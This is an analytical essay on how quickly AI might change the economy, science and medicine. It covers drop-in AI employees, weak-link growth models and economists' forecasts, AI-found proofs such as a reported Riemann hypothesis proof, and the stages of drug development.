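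The effects of AI so far don't look like the transformation that people expect from AGI. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed easy to automate.

### An AI that joins the firm like a new employee

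These figures describe tools that people have to fit into their work, so they may be a poor guide to an AI system that could fit itself in. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls blaming slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for what the models still can't do. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants start contributing to an economy without waiting decades for it to reorganise around them. Byrnes thinks AGI could do the same.

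Firms already know how to hire people, and Patel argues that an AI employee would be easier to hire than a person. It could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up what the company's other AI employees had learned. Hiring a person is risky because it is hard to tell a good candidate from a bad one, but a firm that had tested one copy of an AI system could start a thousand more. The AI could also write the software that connected it to the firm's systems, which now takes human engineers months.

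Such a system would remove some causes of delay much more easily than others:

| Cause of delay | Could an AI employee remove it? |
|---|---|
| Companies have to build a product for each job | Mostly, because it could use the software people already use |
| Much of a firm's knowledge is unwritten | Largely, if it can learn from colleagues on the job |
| Users need time to learn a new tool | Partly, because they could give it instructions as they would a colleague |
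| Customers and insurers want a record of safe use | Only partly, because rare failures take time to appear |
| Laws require a licensed or accountable person | No, because legislators and regulators have to act |

The comparison with immigrants also supports the bottom rows. A surgeon who moves abroad may wait years for a licence despite being as skilled as before. Immigrants also usually join firms a few at a time and take jobs that already exist. A company that could hire a million workers tomorrow would have to work out what they should do, who should check their work and who would buy the results.

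Offshoring is another reason for caution about how quickly AI will replace workers. Since the 1990s, American companies have been able to hire skilled programmers in India for a fraction of the American wage. Many did, yet the number of programmers in the United States kept growing. Cheap remote labor evidently wasn't enough to make companies replace most of their American office workers, though an AI employee would be much cheaper still and could work at any hour.

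Patel goes further and treats revenue as a measure of ability. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thinks companies would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. In December 2025 he said the laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude below those earnings. The gap was closer to three, and if the 2026 press reports are right it is now a little over two. At the reported run rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year. If that tripled every year, it would pass $10 trillion in about four years. Growth normally slows long before that, but if it didn't, the transition could not take decades.

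Limited ability or slow institutions could keep AI revenue low, so low revenue alone can't show that AI lacks ability. If Patel is right, revenue should grow rapidly soon after AI learns to do whole jobs. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, revenue might rise, but much of the economy would still take years to reorganise.

Patel expects human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years, and AGI to arrive in the next decade or two. His argument is therefore compatible with slow change for now, and would count against the forecast of decades only if an AI employee arrived.

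### What would change Narayanan's mind

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan discussed whether AI could acquire the abilities it still lacks before it spreads through the economy. Narayanan thought that AI would have to learn many tasks inside real organisations, where mistakes can have serious consequences and few people want to have untested systems tried on them. Cotra suggested that training on games, code and simulations might transfer to messier work, so that an AI system might need 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of 10 million.

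Narayanan and Cotra also disagreed about reliability. Narayanan thought it was a separate problem from capability and would probably take a long time to solve. Cotra thought that one or two abilities might be holding back the rest, in particular noticing one's own mistakes and learning from little data. If those reached human level, she thought, developers wouldn't have to make each application reliable separately. Narayanan thought a long delay was most likely but conceded that it was "not logically required".

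As a test, Cotra then asked Narayanan to suppose that in 2025 or 2026 someone released a fairly general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights, and that worked well enough for him to want to use it. He replied that this would be a big shift and would significantly change his view. Companies now sell agents that can use a browser and an inbox, but GPT-6 Astra's score of 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows suggests that its users would still have to check much of what it did.

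Adoption data could be misleading if AI companies aren't trying very hard to spread today's systems. Cotra worried that they might make just enough money from products to keep going and put most of their effort into AI that speeds up their own research. They wouldn't perfect a personal assistant now if it would be much easier to build later. Slow adoption in 2026 would then be weak evidence about 2030, and the change could seem sudden to everyone outside the companies.

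Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he believed that much of the learning has to happen through deployment and that the companies had had to work harder on products than they had hoped. OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 supported his view. It was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models, which would hardly have been necessary if the models could provide that help themselves.

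### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on software engineers is their fullest answer to the idea of a drop-in AI worker. They chose software because AI is most advanced there, adoption has been exceptionally fast, and few regulations restrict its use. If AI doesn't cause mass layoffs in software, they argue, most other professions should be even safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, executing the plan by designing and writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. AI has shrunk the middle layer. They cite a study of 100,000 developers, apparently the same one that found 30% more releases, in which lines of code rose eightfold. They conclude that the human work of deciding and delivering is now the bottleneck.

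Past studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If coding became instant and nothing else changed, a developer at the low end would get about 10% more done, and one at the high end about 2.6 times as much. A 30% gain would mean coding took up a little under a quarter of the job. This fits their account, but developers putting more changes into each release or writing more private tools could also explain it.

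Supervising coding agents still takes a lot of work. In logs volunteered by open-source developers, only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in the developers' saved changes. When developers let agents work without real supervision, the saved changes introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of human-only work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to become something like crane operators, who control the machine while it does the heavy lifting. They also expect cheaper software to increase demand so much that the world may need more engineers.

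Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about 2026 is good, but their broader claim is that better AI alone will not overcome the limits on deciding and delivering. As AI learns to make one kind of decision, they argue, every firm can delegate it, so people move on to harder decisions that still give a firm an advantage. This assumes that people will remain better than AI at those harder decisions. If they don't, a human decision-maker slows the firm down without improving its choices, and an AI system that knew the business and its users as well as an experienced engineer might take over much of this work.

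Accountability is a stronger barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor first say that teams can't ship important code unchecked because today's AI is too unreliable, which better AI could change. They then argue that even if the technical barriers disappear, society can choose to keep people responsible through norms, law and policy. This barrier lasts only while people keep choosing it. Liability rules and licences already give hospitals and airlines strong reasons to keep a person in charge, but put much less pressure on a start-up selling a phone app, which can let AI decide, build and release as soon as the savings seem worth the mistakes. Such a firm doesn't have to persuade an old organisation to change, and if it undercuts its rivals, they may have only a few years to copy it.

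## What happens to output when nearly every task is automated?

Even if firms adopted AI as soon as it worked, its effect on output would depend on the tasks that people still had to do. Economists disagree about how large that effect would be, even when they imagine the same AI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and AI experts to forecast American growth under several scenarios. In the most dramatic one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The median economist expected the economy to grow by 3.5% a year in that scenario, a pace the United States last exceeded over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper gives an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050. Karger and colleagues found that the experts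 disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

The phrase "most tasks" leaves plenty of room for this disagreement, because growth depends heavily on what happens to the rest.

### The slowest step

Suppose an engineering firm needs 1,000 hours to design a bridge and get it approved, and each step has to wait for the one before. AI then does a share *f* of this work *s* times faster. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

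1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*),

where 1 − *f* is the work that takes as long as ever and *f*/*s* is the time that AI needs for its share. If AI is 1,000 times faster than the engineers, the results are:

| Share of the work that AI does | Hours for the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500.5 | about 2 times |
| 90% | 100.9 | about 10 times |
| 99% | 11 | about 91 times |
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 times |

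Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in the 1960s that adding processors to a computer doesn't speed up steps that have to run one at a time.

Automating the first 90% of the work makes the firm about 10 times faster, and automating the last 1% makes it another 11 times faster. On a single bridge, the first 90% saves about 899 hours, compared with 10 for the last 1%. But the last 1% matters more to a firm that wants to design as many bridges as it can.

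Making AI faster does little if it still can't do the whole job. If AI does 90% of the work on a project, raising its speed from a thousand times an engineer's to a million times only takes the project from 9.9 times faster to just under 10. Similarly, the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

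### From one project to the whole economy

An economy is more flexible than the bridge project. Engineers who have no calculations left to do can help with the approvals, and customers can buy more of whatever has become cheap. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how well the cheap things can replace the scarce ones. If σ is 0.5 and the output of one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another's, people use about 5% more of it relative to the other. They then spend less on it, because the price has fallen by more than use has risen. At σ = 1 their spending doesn't change, and above 1 it rises.

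Economists call tasks "weak links" when σ is below 1, because plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however good its other parts were. He also points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive.

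Now suppose machines supply unlimited output in a share *f* of all tasks, and the people who used to do those tasks spread out evenly over the rest. If the tasks are equally important and σ is below 1, output per worker can't rise by more than a factor of

(1 − *f*) to the power −1/(1 − σ).

The case of σ = 0.5 shows where this comes from. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the task outputs, which is one divided by the average of their reciprocals. If every task starts with an output of 1, total output is also 1. When machines take over 90% of the tasks, output in those tasks becomes unlimited and its reciprocal is zero. Each of the remaining tasks now has ten times as many workers, so its output is 10 and the reciprocal is 0.1. The average reciprocal across all tasks is a tenth of 0.1, or 0.01, so total output is 100. One factor of ten comes from the extra workers, and the other comes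 from the automated tasks no longer limiting total output.

| Share of tasks automated | Maximum gain, σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

When σ is near zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, like the steps of the bridge project. That column therefore shows the result of Amdahl's law with infinitely fast AI.

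Both sides use this formula. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a version of it to explain why growth may accelerate slowly, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive it as part of a case for very fast growth.

Real gains would fall short of these limits, partly because AI output won't be unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the input that people now supply to each task, output can't rise more than tenfold even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most.

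The limits also assume that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. Jones and Tonetti consider a case where machines do, with unlimited productivity, everything a remote worker can do at a computer, which they put at about a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, GDP would rise by less than 20% if nobody changed jobs. If all the displaced workers moved to other tasks and did them as well as the people already doing them, the formula above would allow a gain of 78%. But a translator who has to become an electrician probably can't do the job as well as existing electricians, at least not for some years.

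### Four-fifths of the way already?

Jones and Tonetti think the American economy has already gone through much of this process. They had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in each sector that a person could in principle do, and judge when machines took them over. By this estimate, machines took over most of the tasks that people still did in private business in 1950, raising the automated share from 33% to 81% by 2023. By the formula, with σ = 0.3, shrinking the human share from 67% to 19% would raise output per worker about sixfold in 73 years, or 2.5% a year. That is an ordinary growth rate, close to the 2.3% a year they found in the data for labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income.

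The measurement is fragile. Jones and Tonetti call it "heroic", and their paper is preliminary. They mainly estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. That minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points if ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation is twice the true rate.

The evidence that σ is below 1 is better. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour nearly always find values under 1, and the estimates Jones and Tonetti cite range from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper bounds on σ, because the estimates also include the effect of handing whole tasks to machines. The share of American business income that goes to computers also fits a σ below 1, since it fell from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously.

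Nobody knows whether σ will keep its past value. It describes how tasks combine in production, so better AI needn't change it. But firms might change it by redesigning their products to avoid a scarce task, as a hotel does when it replaces its receptionist with a keypad on the door. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, uses a single constant for the relation between human and AI labour. According to its documentation, the real relation is likely to be much more complex and to change over time.

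### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI companies to how seriously each takes weak links. This explains much of the gap, but the best-known forecasts also differ on how many tasks AI will do, and by when.

The smallest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In 2024 he calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Karger and colleagues. He expected a small *f* because he judged that most tasks exposed to AI were low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. Both estimates cover about a decade of limited automation, so even if Acemoglu is right, the economy could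 still change enormously if AI later took over nearly every task.

A 2019 paper by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones models economic growth under both partial and full automation. In their model, essential tasks that resist automation can hold growth down even when machines do almost everything else. Growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

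Jones and Tonetti estimate the timing of these possibilities by simulating an economy in which new ideas improve machines and better machines help produce new ideas. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (The equations no longer describe a real economy at that point, but growth would be extremely fast before it.) In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

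Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI can replace people in nearly all work. An economy can't quickly produce more people, but it can build more AI workers with what it earns. Doubling the machines and the workers would roughly double output. Doubling the research effort as well would eventually raise productivity by about 25%, according to the US estimate they use, so output would rise to about 2.5 times its starting level. The economy would then have more to invest in the next round of doubling, which would happen faster.

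Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even without better technology, output could grow by more than 30% a year if an AI worker cost about $15,000 to build and the economy saved a fifth of its income. The cost estimate leaves out robots and depends on a rough guess about how much computing a human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, growth would not exceed 30% at 2023 prices. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

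They also consider an economy in which people still do a tenth of the tasks. With σ = 0.5, output can rise a hundredfold. That would be growth of 30% a year if the rise took 17 or 18 years, but less than 5% a year if it took a century. By their own account this is their weakest argument, since nobody knows how many tasks will resist automation or how long the change will take.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks human tasks by complexity and assumes that machines automate the simplest first. What happens to wages depends largely on whether there is a hardest task. If complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are very complex, people always have enough left to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a hardest task and machines learn to do it, wages collapse. Wages can fall even earlier if automation moves faster than firms can build the factories and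 equipment that displaced workers would need.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), output grows by about 2% a year if there is no upper limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do. If there is a limit, machines reach it within 20 years in one scenario and within 5 in another, a range taken from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

### A threshold near the end

The endless tail and the ranking with a top can look the same for a long time. If σ is again 0.5 and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, the limit on output rises by 2% in the first year, 4% a year when people still do half the tasks, 23% when they do a tenth, and 56% when they do a twentieth. The limit's growth rate passes 30%, Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, only when about 8% of tasks are left. If machines instead take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each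 year, the limit rises by 2% a year forever.

We therefore can't learn much from growth statistics about which path we are on. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy where machines will eventually do every task is indistinguishable for 75 years from one where people will always have to do 3% of tasks. Ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't prove that AI won't transform the economy, because growth would look ordinary on either path. But the same arithmetic weakens the case for expecting growth to explode just because AI has gone from doing few tasks to doing most of them.

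The phrase "a great deal near the end" also needs some care, because earlier gains could be large too. A fourfold gain from automating half of all tasks would be enormous by historical standards if it came in ten years. It would look small only compared with the gains that follow, or if it took several generations.

There may well be a threshold, but a system could meet the usual definitions of AGI without reaching it. A system that can do just over half of all work could satisfy the "most" in OpenAI's charter, but at that point output can grow at most about fourfold. Morris and colleagues' "competent AGI" covers most non-physical tasks, which leaves out plumbing and nursing. Korinek and Suh's definition comes closest, since it requires AI to be able to perform every task that people can.

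Even an AI with all human abilities could leave weak links in place. People would still do a task if the law reserved it for them, if a robot cost more than a worker, or if customers insisted on a person. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. The economy could cross the threshold only when a robot hand becomes cheap enough or licensing law changes, years after the arrival of the AI model that made the crossing possible.

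### People as a moving target

Korinek and Suh leave open whether there is a limit to how complex human work can get. Narayanan doubts that AI will reach such a limit. In their May 2025 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor wrote that "humans are a moving target", because when automation makes people's old tasks cheap, they switch to ones that machines can't yet do.

AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to check than at tasks that call for judgement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) expects people to spend less time building things and more time deciding what to build and evaluating the result. He compares this to the move from rowing boats to ships, when engines took over the physical work and crews took on specialised jobs in steering and navigation. He concludes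 that nothing an AI company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The parts of the talk about work don't mention growth models, but they in effect predict Korinek and Suh's endless tail of tasks. On this view, as machines get close to the last human tasks, people find new ones that are harder to specify, so full automation moves further away.

Narayanan's evidence is mostly about employment. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. AI translation was close to human quality almost a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. These cases show that a job can survive after its central task is automated, but they don't show that growth will be slow. People could all have work as athletes and performers while machines expanded the rest of the economy at 30% a year. The tasks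 people move to would hold growth down only if the rest of the economy depended on them. Checking AI's work could be one such task, since a firm can't responsibly sell a medicine or a bridge design that nobody has evaluated.

Jones and Tonetti's model suggests a drawback to this escape. They keep the list of tasks fixed, and they note that when tasks are weak links, adding a new one can easily reduce output. If every AI system creates a need for more human evaluation, people will have plenty to do partly because AI has made production harder to finish.

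AI companies also have a strong incentive to automate the remaining tasks. When machines make most things nearly free and σ is below 1, almost all income goes to the people who do those tasks, so a company that could take them over would be competing for most of the income in the economy. People would therefore have to find new essential work faster than well-funded laboratories could automate it. Persuasive writing was also hard to specify, and AI learned it from examples without anyone writing down the rules. Narayanan doesn't claim that people will always find new work fast enough. He says his framework holds unless something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and he allows that people might be unable to stay in control in some distant future.

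### How to tell whether the end point is receding

The most direct test would track the tasks that people move to. Researchers could list the evaluation and planning work that software engineers took on in 2026, then record when AI can do each item as cheaply and reliably as an engineer. If the new tasks take as long to automate as the old ones did, the point where nearly every task is automated is moving further away. If each new set takes half as long as the one before, people are running out of tasks to move to, even if employment still looks healthy.

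Some of this evidence may arrive soon. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones is growing. They plan to give new models long, messy tasks at regular intervals and have people judge the results. Narayanan's reply would look much weaker if that gap closed, particularly on kinds of work that developers hadn't trained the models to do. It would look stronger if several more generations of models improved quickly on verifiable tasks but hardly at all on open-ended ones. These tests measure ability, though, so they can't show whether firms could do without the human judgement that remains.

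Data on pay and spending would help show whether human judgement is a weak link. If it is, its price should rise as AI makes everything around it cheaper, and AI's share of total income should stay modest, as the computer's did. If AI gets cheaper and still takes a steadily larger share of income, then either machines are moving into new tasks quickly or tasks substitute for one another more easily (a higher σ) than Jones and Tonetti assume. AI companies' revenue is growing very fast, but it is still too small a part of the economy to tell these possibilities apart.

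## Would science and medicine speed up at once?

If capable AI brings sudden benefits to science, they should come first in mathematics, because a proof does not need the laboratory, patients and licence that a new drug does. In 2026 AI systems produced mathematical results surprisingly fast. Medicine, which has many slow physical steps, is a better guide to how soon most people would benefit.

### From Navier–Stokes to Riemann

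In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade.

In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, plus 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer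 can check every step. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reports that mathematicians thought the proof looked correct, but in early December still had less confidence in it than in the later Riemann proof.

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group answers one problem, the model made progress on about one in eleven. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The company says most results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, but outsiders couldn't test this without the model. Mowshowitz wrote that the release solved 90 of the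 top 500 open problems, but didn't say who had ranked them.

OpenAI checked some of these results much more thoroughly than others. It supplied Lean versions of many proofs, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half the results were released without full verification. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one also undermined the other two. It revised 14 more. These 17 manuscripts are a small share of the 722, but they reflect only the errors found almost immediately.

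The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a particular function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes below any given size stays very close to a known estimate. Alpöge published a short note and 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper.

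Volunteers checked the code within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that they first compared the theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, to make sure it was the right one. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several independent programs then checked the proof itself, including two that have been proved never to accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

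*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in an easier setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, constructs a function with a repeated zero at every point that needs counting. The function's degree limits how many zeros it can have, so repeating them tightly limits the number of points. This method relies on derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Alpöge worked out a toy version of a replacement and steered the project towards the real problem. Claude then proposed replacing the repeated zeros with a long chain of operations known as theta lifts. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

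Forecasters had expected a proof much later. A week earlier, the Metaculus forecast was 2035. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested in October that people and AI might find one by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Progress in a field with almost no physical bottlenecks can therefore be fast enough to surprise its experts.

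### A checked proof that nobody understands

Computers could check the Riemann proof in a day, but people will need far longer to understand it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was delighted by the result but noted that no human yet fully understood it, according to *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026). By early December, no journal had published a complete version that people could read. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team had cut the code to about 76,000 lines. That is less than half a percent of the original 17 million, so a readable account may be closer than the original length suggests.

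The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its rules require a published solution that survives two years of scrutiny. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules come from "a pre-AI era".

De Toffoli and Duede take the complaint further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, and that the AI proofs have given people no insight yet. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics. Whether Alpöge's proof contains ideas that work elsewhere is still unknown.

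However, a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be useful even before anyone understood it. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers on what follows if the hypothesis is true, and those conclusions would no longer depend on an unproved assumption. The practical effect would be small, because most experts already believe the hypothesis. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is guaranteed to work if a generalised form of the hypothesis holds. Programmers have for decades used a randomised version that doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

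AI may also have sped up the proof rather than made it possible. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had been writing a 940-page manuscript on the same problem without AI, and Alpöge's announcement prompted him to release it unfinished. He says it has serious gaps. If he or someone else can repair them, AI saved mathematicians at most a few years on the hypothesis itself.

### From an idea to an approved drug

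Drug development begins with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. Finding a good target can take decades of basic research. The table starts after a target has been found. Its first four rows come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010), and the rest from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (Biotechnology Innovation Organization, 2021).

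| Stage | Typical time | Share that go on | Could more intelligence shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1 year | 80% | Yes, by predicting which will bind |
| Develop the best into a promising series | 1.5 years | 75% | Yes, with fewer rounds of trial and error |
| Refine strength, safety and absorption | 2 years | 85% | Yes, but chemists still have to make and test the molecules |
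| Test in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% | Partly, because toxic effects take time to appear |
| Phase 1: test safety in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% | A little, through planning and recruitment |
| Phase 2: look for signs that the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% | Partly, by choosing better doses and patients |
| Phase 3: confirm the effect in a large group | 3.3 years | 58% | Mainly if the drug has a large effect |
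| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | Partly, by preparing and analysing documents |

Developing a drug takes about 16 years, and about 8% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. If AI did the first four stages instantly and nothing else changed, development would still take ten and a half years. Excellent drug candidates designed in January 2027 would reach pharmacies in 2037.

AI could help more by preventing failures. Most drugs that fail in phase 2 do so because they don't work well enough, often as a result of a poorly chosen target. If a better understanding of biology doubled the phase 2 success rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. But those medicines would not arrive sooner, so patients would see no benefit for years and then a large improvement.

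The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known exception to these timelines. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all the time in between. Companies saved time by overlapping trial phases and building production lines before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The epidemic also sped up the trials, because volunteers who received a placebo caught the disease quickly enough to show a difference from those who were vaccinated.

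Trials also go faster when a drug works very well. Suppose researchers give 5,000 people a drug to prevent heart attacks and compare them with 5,000 people who don't take it, 2% of whom have a heart attack each year. To have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that cuts the risk by a fifth, they need to observe about 840 heart attacks, which takes almost five years. For a drug that halves the risk, they need only about 90, which takes seven months.

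The leukaemia drug imatinib followed this pattern. Researchers found the chromosome abnormality behind the disease in 1960, but doctors did not give the drug to patients until 1998. Nearly all patients on higher doses responded, and American regulators approved it in 2001. AI might have shortened the 38 years before that first use, although researchers spent some of that time inventing the laboratory tools they needed to discover the drug.

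Even a very effective drug needs enough testing to reveal its harms. Researchers have to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000. A seven-month trial also can't reveal a harm that takes three years to develop.

### How AI-designed drugs have done

Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many molecules from companies built around AI succeeded in clinical trials (*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, 2024). In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, but the sample is too small to distinguish this from the usual 29%. We would expect roughly these results if AI had become good at designing molecules that are safe and behave predictably in the body, but not yet at choosing which biological process to target.

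Results for individual drugs are mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose slightly over 12 weeks in those on the highest dose and fell in those on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Takeda reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug whose designers relied heavily on computer simulation, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. But BenevolentAI's eczema drug failed in phase 2 in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels after promising early results did not last. At the start of 2026, regulators had not yet approved a new molecule widely accepted as AI's discovery.

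These drugs are weak evidence about today's AI, since most of them came from systems built around 2020. If the models of 2026 are far better at choosing targets, the first convincing evidence from patients will probably come in the 2030s.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei accepts much of this and is still optimistic. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days, and asks what besides intelligence would limit it. He names five factors:

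- Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own speed.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and public distrust restrict what people will allow.
- Physical laws can't be broken.

Amodei nevertheless thinks that such a system could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argues that most of the progress comes from a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as ways to read genomes, edit genes and reprogram immune cells. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or equipment. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, ten years would bring a century's worth. He expects the slow factors to dominate at first, but thinks that AI would gradually find ways around them, for instance by designing experiments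 that need less time or drugs that need smaller trials.

Amodei's main example is CRISPR, the gene-editing method. Scientists noticed the repeated DNA sequences behind it in bacteria in 1987 but took another 25 years to turn them into an editing tool. Amodei takes the delay as a sign that too few talented people were looking. That explains part of the delay, but scientists also had to sequence many bacteria and viruses before they could see that the DNA between the repeats came from viruses. A brilliant AI system in 1990 would have lacked that evidence and might have had to wait for it.

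The trial times in the table are the biggest obstacle to his forecast. He expects that the compressed century could eliminate most cancer, but a typical drug now takes longer than that entire period to go from its first patient to approval. The forecast requires either drugs as effective as imatinib for most diseases, or regulators who accept early signs of benefit in place of long follow-up. Both are possible, but the second depends on people's willingness to take risks. Even if he is right, the benefits would build up over a decade.

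### More papers, slower progress?

In July 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published "Could AI slow science?", which questions whether faster discovery would produce faster progress. They point out that scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, while measures of progress have stayed flat or fallen. They compare AI tools that produce more findings to extra lanes on a motorway when a tollbooth is holding up the traffic.

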